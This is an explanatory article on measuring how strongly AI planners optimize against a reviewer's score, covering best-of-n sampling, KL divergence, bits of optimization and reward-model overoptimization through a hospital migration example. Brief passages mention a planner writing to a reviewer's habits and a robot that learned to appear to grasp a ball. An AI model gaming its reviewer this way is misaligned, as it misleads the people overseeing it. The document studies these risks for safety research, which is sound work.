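# Measuring selection pressure by the number of candidates or bits of optimization

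## Searching for the plan a reviewer will approve

Many AI systems plan by having a language model write several complete answers to a request, ranking them with a scoring step, and going ahead with the top one. Selection pressure is how strongly such a procedure favors high scores. Picking the best of a million drafts applies far more of it than picking the better of two. This matters for safety because the score usually stands in for something harder to check, and a long search finds options that score well by mistake as well as good ones. If researchers could measure the pressure, they might be able to work out how much is too much, and a company or a regulator could write that limit into a rule.

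This practice is now common. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes programming agents that attempt a repair several times and a verifier that selects which attempt to submit. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a variant in which a language model compares the attempts in pairs. The model does this better from short summaries than from the full record of each attempt.

### Sixty-four plans for a hospital

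Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new computer system and asks an AI to plan the move. The AI drafts 64 plans. A reviewer scores each plan from a one-page summary, and the hospital carries out the plan with the highest score.

Each of the 64 drafts is a *candidate*, a complete plan written before anybody chooses. If nobody were choosing, the AI would have written only one plan. Which plan it wrote would have depended partly on chance, because language models sample their text. One run might produce a cautious ward-by-ward move, and another a single switch over a weekend. The *base distribution* gives the probability that the AI produces each possible plan when nothing selects among them.

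The *approval score* is the reviewer's mark, which the search is meant to raise. The *true value* of a plan is how good it is by the standard the mark is meant to track, which here is roughly whether the hospital ends up with complete records and unharmed patients. The two can differ even when the reviewer is careful. Suppose the old system stores allergies as free text, which the new one cannot read. A plan that leaves out the months of work needed to convert those notes is shorter and cheaper, and on one page it may well look better.

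If the AI adds 576 drafts to the original 64, for a total of 640, the winning mark can only rise or stay the same. The winner's true value may also rise at first, but it may later fall while the mark keeps rising, because the extra drafts are mostly plans that look better because of what they leave out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this *overoptimization* in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

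### Why the winner disappoints

A reviewer can be right on average and still be wrong about the winner. We can treat each mark as the plan's true value plus an error, with errors that average zero over all the plans. The hospital picked the plan with the highest mark of the 64, and that plan got its mark partly because it was good and partly because its error was favourable.

If three plans are all worth exactly zero and the reviewer's errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of one, the highest of the three scores will average 0.85. With 64 such plans it will average about 2.3, all of it error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that selecting the highest estimate is enough to produce it, even when the estimates are unbiased. They propose using Bayesian methods to lower high estimates before trusting them, which works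 to the extent that one knows how large the errors are.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. With 16 test items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 separate items. With 256, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. The loops reused the same test items in every round, so these figures include luck accumulated over many choices. A hospital that chose once would face a smaller version of the problem, but a reviewer with one page per plan would also have less evidence than 256 test items provide.

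A plan can fall short of its score without overoptimization, which occurs when more search makes the outcome worse. With the three worthless plans, the hospital loses nothing by choosing the top one, though it gets less than the score suggested. Gao and colleagues show that if true value and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected true value keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. More search can make the outcome worse only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

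Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about this. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* credits the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

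The law covers several different failures. *Embedded Agency* repeats a list of four that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant drew up in 2018, and each has a hospital version:

- *Regressional*: the reviewer's marks contain noise, and the winner has had more than its share of luck.
- *Extremal*: the search reaches plans so unlike any the reviewer has handled that marks and merit no longer go together.
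- *Causal*: good plans tend to have tidy timetables because their makers understood the old system, and choosing for tidy timetables does not supply the understanding.
- *Adversarial*: the planner has worked out the reviewer's habits and writes to them.

### Reviewers, judges and reward models

A study of research proposals comes fairly close to the hospital's situation, with real experts as the reviewers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the first stage, in which an AI system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts then scored written proposals from the AI and from humans. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out the proposals. Each spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea, without knowing whether a person or a model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet,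 from 2024) had produced it, and other experts reviewed the results blind. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, the AI ideas scored 6.0 as proposals and 4.1 after they were carried out. The human ideas scored 4.8 both times.

Experts' approval of a plan on paper can therefore be badly wrong, and more so for one source of plans than for another. It is harder to tell how much of the drop came from the search. Ranking thousands of drafts would produce this pattern, but so would a model that writes plausible proposals without any ranking, and Si and colleagues did not vary the number of drafts. The tournament also ranked drafts with its own ranker rather than the experts' scores.

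Experiments that vary the amount of search need far more scores than people can supply, so most of them replace the reviewer with a model. This is usually a *reward model*, a language model trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. OpenAI describes this arrangement in a post on measuring Goodhart's law, where evaluating the true objective requires people to check each answer carefully and the reward model's prediction serves as a proxy that is easier to obtain.

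Gao and colleagues also used a model to supply the true value. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the humans, and its preferences trained smaller reward models, which served as the approval score. This let the experimenters look up the true value of any answer, however many they drew. But the design leaves out the gap between human labels and what people want, and the paper acknowledges that labels can miss this. Its example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. For the hospital, that gap is most of the problem. When such an experiment finds that true value peaks after a certain amount of search, the finding is about one model's agreement with another, and the figure does not carry over to a person reading summaries.

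A language model that marks plans against written criteria, usually called a model judge, is also only a proxy for a human reviewer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat, and other work in which two small judges gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a judge's overall ratings of 180 outputs correlated at about 0.7 with those of a human expert. That figure is probably inflated, since the expert could see the judge's marks while rating. The disagreements were also systematic, which is a problem when searching against such a judge because the search can repeatedly find the same mistake. And a correlation over 180 ordinary outputs gives little assurance about the single output selected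 because the judge rated it highly.

### How far selection moves the planner

Selection changes what the hospital ends up doing. Before selection, each plan has its probability under the base distribution; after selection, the plans that the reviewer likes have become more probable and the others less so. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, puts a single number on the size of that change. For each plan, divide its probability after selection by its probability before, and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting each plan by how often it comes up *after* selection. With $\pi_0$ for the base distribution and $\pi$ for the distribution after selection, the formula (which Hazewinkel, in *Kullback-Leibler information*, writes with other letters) is

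$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible plans $x$.

Suppose the AI only writes three plans. Plan A moves the records ward by ward, plan B runs the old and new systems side by side for a time, and plan C switches everything over in one weekend. The reviewer is biased toward plan C, and selection shifts the probabilities as follows.

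| Plan | Before selection | After selection | Ratio | Log of ratio (base 2) | After × log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ward by ward | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1 | −1/4 |
| B, side by side | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, one weekend | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last column adds up to 1/4, so the KL divergence is a quarter of a bit. If a stricter search always ended in plan C, the sum would have a single term, 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4), which is 2 bits. If selection didn't change the probabilities, every ratio would be 1 and the divergence would be zero.

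The order of the two distributions matters. If they were swapped in the formula for the strict search, the term for plan A would contain the logarithm of (1/2)/0, which would make the result infinite.

If the reviewer had instead been biased toward plan B, the figures in the second and third rows would swap and the total would still be a quarter of a bit. This holds even if plan B is the safest of the three and plan C is the one that loses the allergy notes, because the formula doesn't include the plans' true value. KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the planner from its unselected behaviour, regardless of direction.

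The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives *bits*. Each bit corresponds to a halving, so singling out something that had a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, 1/4 takes two, and 1/64 takes six. The natural logarithm, which most of the research literature uses, gives *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats, so the quarter of a bit in the table is 0.17 nats, the strict search is 1.39 nats, and 10 nats are 14.4 bits. The same amount of selection is a smaller number in nats than in bits, so two papers that seem to disagree may be using different units.

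### What the number would be for

A shared measure can help compare how strongly two teams optimized when, for example, one drafts 64 plans and keeps the best, while the other trains its planner for a week against the reviewer's marks. In one post, OpenAI uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place, but adds that "not all nats are equal". Gao and colleagues go further and advise against using it to compare different methods, because training uses far more KL divergence than drafting and choosing does for a similar effect.

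The intended use was prediction. If true value reliably began to fall at a certain amount of search, and that amount followed a regular law, an engineer could estimate the turning point in advance instead of finding it by carrying out a bad plan.

As well as making predictions, people can use these measures to set a *cap*, a limit chosen before the search begins. The hospital might allow the AI at most 64 drafts, or any search that stays within 3 nats of the base distribution. Nobody has to know a plan's true value to enforce the cap. But the cap doesn't account for how good the reviewer is. A limit of 64 drafts that is safe enough when a specialist spends a day on each could be reckless when a tired manager skims them.

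The simplest of the three measures in use is the number of candidates, which is 64 in the hospital's case. The other two are KL divergence and bits of optimization. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines bits of optimization by the share of all possibilities that rank at least as high as the one the search reached; a smaller share means more bits. The hospital drafts a fixed number of plans and keeps the one with the highest mark. For this procedure, as long as no two plans get the same mark, the number of drafts alone determines the KL divergence, whatever the plans are about and whoever marks them.

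## Best-of-n sampling and the KL divergence it produces

Researchers call the hospital's procedure of keeping the highest-scoring of n candidates *best-of-n sampling*, though some papers call it rejection sampling or reranking. The planner samples each candidate independently from the base distribution, and the search doesn't change the planner.

One attraction of best-of-n sampling is that only the order of the scores matters. A reviewer who marks out of 100 picks the same draft as one who marks out of 10, as long as both rank the drafts the same way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used the method, with n as high as 2,048, to test how well automatic scores for summaries remain reliable when someone optimizes against them. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) applied it to a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. The model wrote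 4, 16 or 64 answers, and a reward model chose one.

### What the extra candidates buy

Suppose the AI drafts 65 plans, one is set aside at random, and the reviewer marks all 65. If there are no ties, each plan is equally likely to have the top mark, so the spare plan has it one time in 65. The best of the other 64 therefore beats an unselected plan with probability 64/65, or 98.5%. For n candidates the probability is n/(n+1), which is also the average share of the AI's possible plans that the winner outscores. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give this argument in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and prove that ties can only lower the probability, if a tie counts as half a win.

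The 98.5% is the selected answer's win rate as judged by the same reward model that selected it. In WebGPT, people compared answers from the largest model with and without selection, and they preferred the best-of-64 answer 68% of the time. Part of the difference is noise, because people often disagree about which of two decent answers is better, so even a perfect reward model would not have reached 98.5% with them. Still, selection can produce a near-perfect win rate under the reward model but a moderate improvement for users.

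The winner's lead in score depends on how the scores are spread, so its rank alone doesn't show how large the lead is. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's expected lead over an average candidate is 1.03 standard deviations with 4 candidates, 1.77 with 16 and 2.34 with 64, according to the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For 1,000 candidates, the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24, only about three times the lead with 4.

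The lead grows roughly as √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, but this expression estimates its size poorly. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) show in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* that at n = 500 it gives 3.53, while the true figure is 3.04. They advise against using it "unless n is fantastically large".

### From candidates to nats

The KL divergence of best-of-n can be computed from ranks alone. Let a plan's rank u be the share of the base distribution that scores lower than it, so u is near 0 for the worst plans and near 1 for the best. If there are no ties, the rank of an unselected plan is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 over that range.

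The winner of n candidates has a rank below u only if all n of them do. Each does so with probability u, so all of them do with probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative of this, n uⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by the density before selection, which is 1, gives the ratio that goes into the KL divergence. (It is never more than n, a limit that becomes useful when the concern is rare harmful plans.) The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the plans that win:

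$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(n\,u^{n-1}\right)\right] = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$$

The remaining average is an integral with a simple answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\ln u\;du = -\frac{1}{n}$$

Substituting it gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With one candidate the result is zero, as it should be, and the scores themselves have dropped out.

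| Candidates (n) | Winner's average rank | Expected lead, bell-curve scores (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 4.28 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Best-of-n sampling produces a KL divergence slightly below ln n, which is the divergence of a plan picked at random from the top 1/n of the distribution. Best-of-n is a little less strict because the winner sometimes comes from further down. With 64 candidates, more than a third of searches contain no plan from the top 1/64, and this lowers the divergence by almost one nat.

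The KL divergence also depends on the rule for stopping. Suppose a reviewer rejects plans one at a time until one reaches a fixed pass mark that 1 plan in 64 can reach. This takes 64 plans on average, but Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence is ln 64, or 4.16 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64. For the same average number of plans, this rule adds about 1 nat but raises the winner's chance of beating a fresh plan only from 98.5% to 99.2%.

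When n is large, the subtracted term (n−1)/n is close to 1, so the divergence is about ln n − 1. Each additional nat requires multiplying the number of candidates by e, about 2.7, so going one nat beyond best-of-1,000 takes about 2,700 candidates. A divergence of 20 nats would take 1.3 billion. OpenAI describes this as the method's main limitation, because best-of-n can apply only a small amount of optimization. Developers who want more usually turn to reinforcement learning, which trains the model against the score.

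When the hospital's AI picks the best of 640 drafts instead of 64, the KL divergence rises from 3.17 to 5.46 nats. If the scores are normally distributed, the best draft's expected score rises from 2.34 to about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, an increase of about a third for ten times as many drafts.

### When the formula is too high

For years, researchers treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower. The formula's derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. Giving every distinct plan a different score doesn't guarantee this, because the planner may write the same plan twice.

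The planner from the hospital example shows how large the error can be. It writes plan A, the ward-by-ward move, with probability 1/2, and plans B and C with probability 1/4 each. Suppose the reviewer ranks A lowest and C, the one-weekend switch, highest. Best-of-n selects A only if all n drafts are A, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ. It selects C unless every draft is A or B, so C has probability 1 − (3/4)ⁿ. Plan B has the remaining probability.

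| Candidates (n) | Probability of ending in plan C | Formula (nats) | Actual KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 99% | 1.84 | 1.33 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 3.17 | 1.39 |
| 60,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 1.39 |

With 64 drafts, the search almost always picks plan C, so adding more drafts has almost no effect. The divergence levels off at ln 4, or 1.39 nats, while the formula keeps rising without limit. In general, the ceiling is ln(1/p), where p is the base probability of the top-scoring plan. Beirami and colleagues use an even smaller example, with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

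The formula's accuracy depends on n times the base probability of the winning plan. If the product is far above 1, the planner would have written that plan many times in n drafts, and the formula is much too high. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With 64 candidates and no plan likelier than one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats, which is negligible. The exact wording of a plan several pages long is normally far less likely than that. But for prompts with short answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was clearly too high for a small Gemma model once n reached about 20.

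Coarse marks cause the same problem even when every draft is different. Suppose the hospital's reviewer gives whole marks out of ten, 5% of all possible drafts would get a ten, and ties are broken at random. The search can't do better than a random pick among the tens, so its KL divergence can never exceed ln 20, about 3.0 nats. After about a hundred drafts, more drafts barely change the result.

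The formula errs on the cautious side for anyone who wants an upper limit. A hospital that allows 64 drafts can be sure that selection moves the planner by no more than 3.17 nats, whatever the plans and marks look like. Newer theoretical work uses the formula this way. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for example, cites it as a bound in a proof. In comparisons between methods, however, published curves that used the formula may have overstated how far best-of-n moved from the base distribution, which would have made it look less efficient than it was.

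Beirami and colleagues also offer a better estimate for anyone who can look up ε, the probability that the base distribution gives to the winning output. A developer running the model can usually compute this from the model's own word-by-word probabilities. An outside reviewer usually can't. The estimate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right] + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right]\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

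and the developer averages it over repeated searches. The factor (1−ε)ⁿ is the chance that n drafts would all miss this particular output. When the output is so rare that a miss was almost certain, the first part dominates and the expression returns to the old formula. When a miss was almost impossible, only the second part survives and the result is ln(1/ε), the ceiling. For the three-plan planner with 16 drafts it gives 1.34 nats, close to the true 1.33 and well below the formula's 1.84.

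The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average also never falls below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials were consistent with it. The estimate can be erratic when the top output is rare. In one of their examples, the planner had five possible outputs, and the best had a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The divergence levelled off early, which could easily have been mistaken for a sign that the search was finished. It stayed flat until n reached about 10,000, then climbed again as the search began to find the rare output.

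### One pool of drafts for every n

An experimenter also wants to know how true value changes as n grows. The obvious method, running best-of-64 many times and averaging the winners' true values, is wasteful because each run uses 64 drafts to produce one figure, and best-of-16 needs a new set of runs.

Nakano and colleagues describe a cheaper way in an appendix. Draw one pool of N candidates, with N at least as large as the biggest n of interest, and sort them by approval score from worst to best. Then consider every possible group of n candidates from the pool. The candidate in position i wins a group if it belongs to the group and all the other n−1 members come from the i−1 candidates below it. Counting those groups gives its weight in the average:

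$$\text{estimated true value of best-of-}n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, V_i$$

Here Vᵢ is the true value of the candidate in position i, and the symbol with n above k is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There is no need to list the groups, because the weights already account for how many there are.

Suppose four hospital plans have true values of 2, 5, 6 and 3, listed from the lowest approval score to the highest. The top-scoring plan, with a true value of 3, is the one that leaves out the allergy notes.

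| Position by approval score | True value | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 3 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated true value** | | **4.0** | **4.33** | **3.75** | **3.0** |

The top plan is in three of the six possible pairs, so it gets half the weight at n = 2. The estimate rises from 4.0 to 4.33 and then falls to 3.0, which is a small example of overoptimization. Checking four plans was enough to estimate the whole curve.

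The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many pools, but the estimate from a single pool can be noisy. When n is close to N, nearly all the weight falls on the last few candidates, and at n = N the estimate is just the true value of one plan. A pool of 64 therefore gives a fairly steady estimate for best-of-4 and a very noisy one for best-of-64. Nakano and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over many questions, each with its own pool.

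They also used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, to provide the true values. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected its scores to be too high at larger n, because a long enough search would overoptimize the second model as well. Pooling reduces the number of drafts needed, but it doesn't make the second model's scores more accurate.

### Softening the choice

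The only control in best-of-n sampling is the number of candidates, which must be a whole number. One candidate gives a KL divergence of zero, two give 0.19 nats, three give 0.43 and four give 0.64. A hospital that capped the divergence at 0.1 nats couldn't select at all, because even two candidates would exceed the cap.

Claudio Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proposed a version of best-of-n with a second control in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). The planner still drafts n candidates, but the choice among them is partly random. A candidate with approval score r is chosen with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ is the *temperature*. For example, three drafts with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1% at a temperature of 0.1, and 39%, 35% and 26% at a temperature of 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary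 best-of-n, which always chooses the top draft. At very high temperatures, all drafts have nearly equal chances, so the result approaches the base distribution. With 64 drafts and no ties, the hospital can therefore set the divergence anywhere between zero and 3.17 nats by changing only the temperature.

If the temperature stays fixed and n grows, the search approaches the *tilted distribution*. This takes the base probability of every plan x, multiplies it by exp(r(x)/λ), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

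$$\pi_\lambda(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}$$

Theorists care about the exponentially tilted distribution because no other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base has a higher average approval score. Computing it directly for a language model is usually infeasible, since that requires a sum over every text the model could write, but soft best-of-n approximates it using only drafts and their scores.

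Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that the gap closes at a rate of 1/n, and that no faster rate is possible in general. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the search's actual output is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

With 64 drafts at a temperature of 0.5, this falls to about 0.02 nats. The same guarantee at a temperature of 0.1 would take roughly 250,000 drafts, because a low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the best plans, and a small pool probably doesn't contain any of them.

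Finer control is the more dependable advantage of softening, since it is less clear how much efficiency it adds. In a three-output example in the same paper, ordinary best-of-n scored noticeably lower than the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence until n reached about 50, while the soft version stayed close throughout. But Beirami and colleagues, who measured success by how often the selected output beats an unselected one, found ordinary best-of-n very close to the optimum in their own examples.

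The price is that n no longer fixes the divergence. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove an upper bound for scores between 0 and 1:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-1/\lambda}}$$

With 64 drafts and a temperature of 0.5, this bound is 1.90 nats, and it stays below 1/λ, here 2 nats, however many drafts the planner writes. So the temperature alone can cap the divergence. But the bound is very loose. If the scores are percentile ranks, a direct calculation shows that the tilted distribution at that temperature is only 0.15 nats from the base. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that soft best-of-n with a finite number of drafts is always closer to the base than its tilted distribution is, so the true divergence in that case is below 0.15 nats.

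The same paper gives an estimate that needs only the winning probabilities of the drafts in the pool. Each probability is multiplied by n, and the estimate is the average of the logarithms of these products, weighted by the probabilities. For the three drafts above, it is 0.45 nats at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.01 nats at a temperature of 1. Averaged over many pools, the estimate is an upper bound on the true divergence. An auditor who could see the marks and the temperature could calculate it without access to the model.

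Aminian and colleagues found that soft best-of-n helped when the approval score was a poor guide to true value. Soft best-of-n also depends on the size of the scores, whereas ordinary best-of-n uses only their order. If the reviewer starts scoring out of 10 instead of out of 1 and the temperature stays the same, the effect is the same as cutting the temperature to a tenth. Aminian and colleagues avoid this by converting every score to a percentile rank, using 256 sample answers for each prompt. A hospital that capped soft best-of-n would have to specify the temperature and the scoring scale as well as the number of drafts.

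## Bits of optimization

Bits of optimization describe the plan that a search reached, while KL divergence describes the search procedure. Two hospitals that each take the best of 64 drafts both have a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, even if one found a superb plan and the other was unlucky.

To calculate them, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* puts the possible outcomes in order of preference, finds the share that is at least as good as the outcome reached, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. If $P_0$ stands for probability under the base distribution and $r$ for the approval score, a plan $x$ has

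$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 P_0\big(r \ge r(x)\big)$$

Suppose an AI can write eight equally likely plans, each with a different score. Reaching the best plan takes 3 bits of optimization, because only one plan in eight scores that high. The second-best takes 2 bits, because two plans in eight score at least that high, and the third-best takes about 1.4. The worst takes none. In Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), an outcome at the 50th percentile has 1 bit and an outcome at the 75th has 2.

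Ties lower the number of bits. Altair gives the example of three coin flips in which more heads are better. Three heads come up in one out of eight cases, so that result has 3 bits. Two heads have only 1 bit, because half of all cases contain at least two.

The measure needs probabilities as well as a ranking. *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that a ranking alone can show whether a process is moving upward, but not which of two processes is optimizing more strongly.

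### Three figures for the best of 64

The expected number of bits from best-of-n sampling can be calculated exactly if there are no ties. Let s be the share of possible plans that score at least as high as an unselected draft. Then s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so −ln s is distributed like the waiting time, in hours, for a random event that happens once an hour on average. The winner has the smallest s of the n drafts, so its −ln s corresponds to the longest of n waits.

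Imagine n clocks that each ring once, after such a wait. The first ring comes after 1/n hours on average. With n−1 clocks left, the next takes another 1/(n−1) hours, and so on until the last clock, which takes one more hour by itself. The total is the nth harmonic number, Hₙ, and dividing by ln 2 converts it from nats to bits:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bits}] = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n\right) = \frac{H_n}{\ln 2}$$

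For 64 drafts this comes to 6.8 bits, while the KL divergence of the same search is 4.6 bits. A third measure uses the density ratio, which is how many times more likely selection makes a particular plan. For best-of-64 this ratio approaches 64 for the very best plans, which gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

The differences are easier to see with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1/64, every plan in that fraction becomes exactly 64 times more likely and every other plan becomes impossible. The logarithm of the ratio is 6 bits for every plan it can pick, so the average and the maximum are both 6 bits.

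| Measure (bits) | One unselected draft | Best of 64 | Quantilizer, q = 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bits by Yudkowsky's definition | 1.44 | 6.84 | 7.44 |
| Largest log density ratio | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 4.58 | 6 |

Yudkowsky's measure averages, in bits, how rare it is to do at least as well as the winner. It counts luck as optimization, so a single candidate with no selection still averages 1.44 bits. Altair is also uneasy about this, and expects the difference in bits between two states to be more useful than either state's figure. KL divergence averages the log of how much more likely selection made the winner. The largest log ratio is that log for the one candidate whose probability rises by the largest factor.

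One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The commenter argued that if every optimizer reached at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter wanted to compare the probability of the actual event with and without optimization, which for a planner is the density ratio.

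These differences matter when someone sets a limit in bits. A limit of 6 bits allows 35 drafts by Yudkowsky's measure, 64 by the largest log ratio and 172 by KL divergence. When n is large, increasing it adds nearly the same number of bits by all three measures. Going from 64 drafts to 640, for example, adds about 3.3 bits.

Bits also vary from one search to the next. Among hospitals that pick the best of 64 drafts, one in ten ends up with a plan below 4.8 bits and one in ten with a plan above 9.2. A cap on bits would therefore penalize some hospitals for lucky searches. A cap on expected bits would avoid this, but it would be equivalent to a cap on the number of drafts.

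### What counts as a possibility

The number of bits depends on what else could have happened. Suppose a program has to print a whole number, smaller numbers are better, and it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are ten billion possible outputs and the program has achieved 33 bits. If the printer can handle twenty digits, the program has achieved 66 bits, even though the task is just as trivial.

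When every possibility counts equally, the number of bits depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. In the example of the planner with only three plans, suppose plan C, the weekend switch, again has the top mark. One plan out of three is that good, which gives 1.58 bits. But if someone lists the weekend switch as two plans with the same mark, one for Saturday and one for Sunday, then two plans out of four are that good and the figure falls to 1 bit. Using the planner's own probabilities avoids this problem. The weekend switch has a total probability of 1/4 however finely it is divided, so it always has 2 bits.

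Altair's earlier *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) uses the probabilities of what would happen next if no optimizer were present, which can be very hard to specify. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares several definitions, notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and says that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. A language model that drafts plans is an unusually easy case, because its default is whatever it writes when nobody selects among its drafts, and anyone who can run the model can sample those.

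However, the default changes with the planner. Suppose the hospital replaces its AI with a stronger one whose typical draft would have been one in a million for the old model. A single unselected draft from the new AI has about 20 bits measured against the old model's drafts, but only 1 or 2 measured against the new model's. Under a cap that counts from the new model's base distribution, that draft would count as no search, even if the reviewer has never seen plans like it. Yudkowsky describes the same effect in people, who give little credit to solutions they find obvious, no matter how hard a chimpanzee would find them.

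Bits don't measure effort either. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives two puzzles in which a random guess has the same chance of success. One is a subtraction. The other is to find values that make a logical formula true, a problem with no known efficient general method. Solving either one counts as the same number of bits. That is a serious flaw in a measure of intelligence, but it matters less for plan review, because the reviewer's mistakes depend on which plan they receive, not on how much computing it took to find.

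### How much better the plan is

Armstrong objected that bits measure how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one, but is only slightly better, "is not one to fear". A commenter replied that the small gain is due to the problem. If all solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to find one of that half, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

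The reply is right about value, but a search against an approval score still uses those extra bits. If half the hospital's possible plans would score at least 0.99, best-of-64 reaches that level with its first bit. It uses the other 5.8 bits, on average, to choose among plans whose scores differ by less than 0.01, so the reviewer's errors could easily decide the order.

Because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, the average number of bits can also rise while the average score falls. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have scores of 0, 3 and 4. A planner that always gets 3 averages 0.58 bits. A planner that gets 0 half the time and 4 the other half averages 0.79 bits, though its average score is only 2.

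mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, looked for a measure that takes the size of the scores into account. One attempt replaces the share of *plans* at least as good as the winner with their share of the default expected score, counting each plan's score from the worst one possible. For example, give plans A, B and C marks of 2, 6 and 7. Counted from the worst, these are 0, 4 and 5. B and C are equally likely, so C supplies 5/9 of the total and has 0.85 bits.

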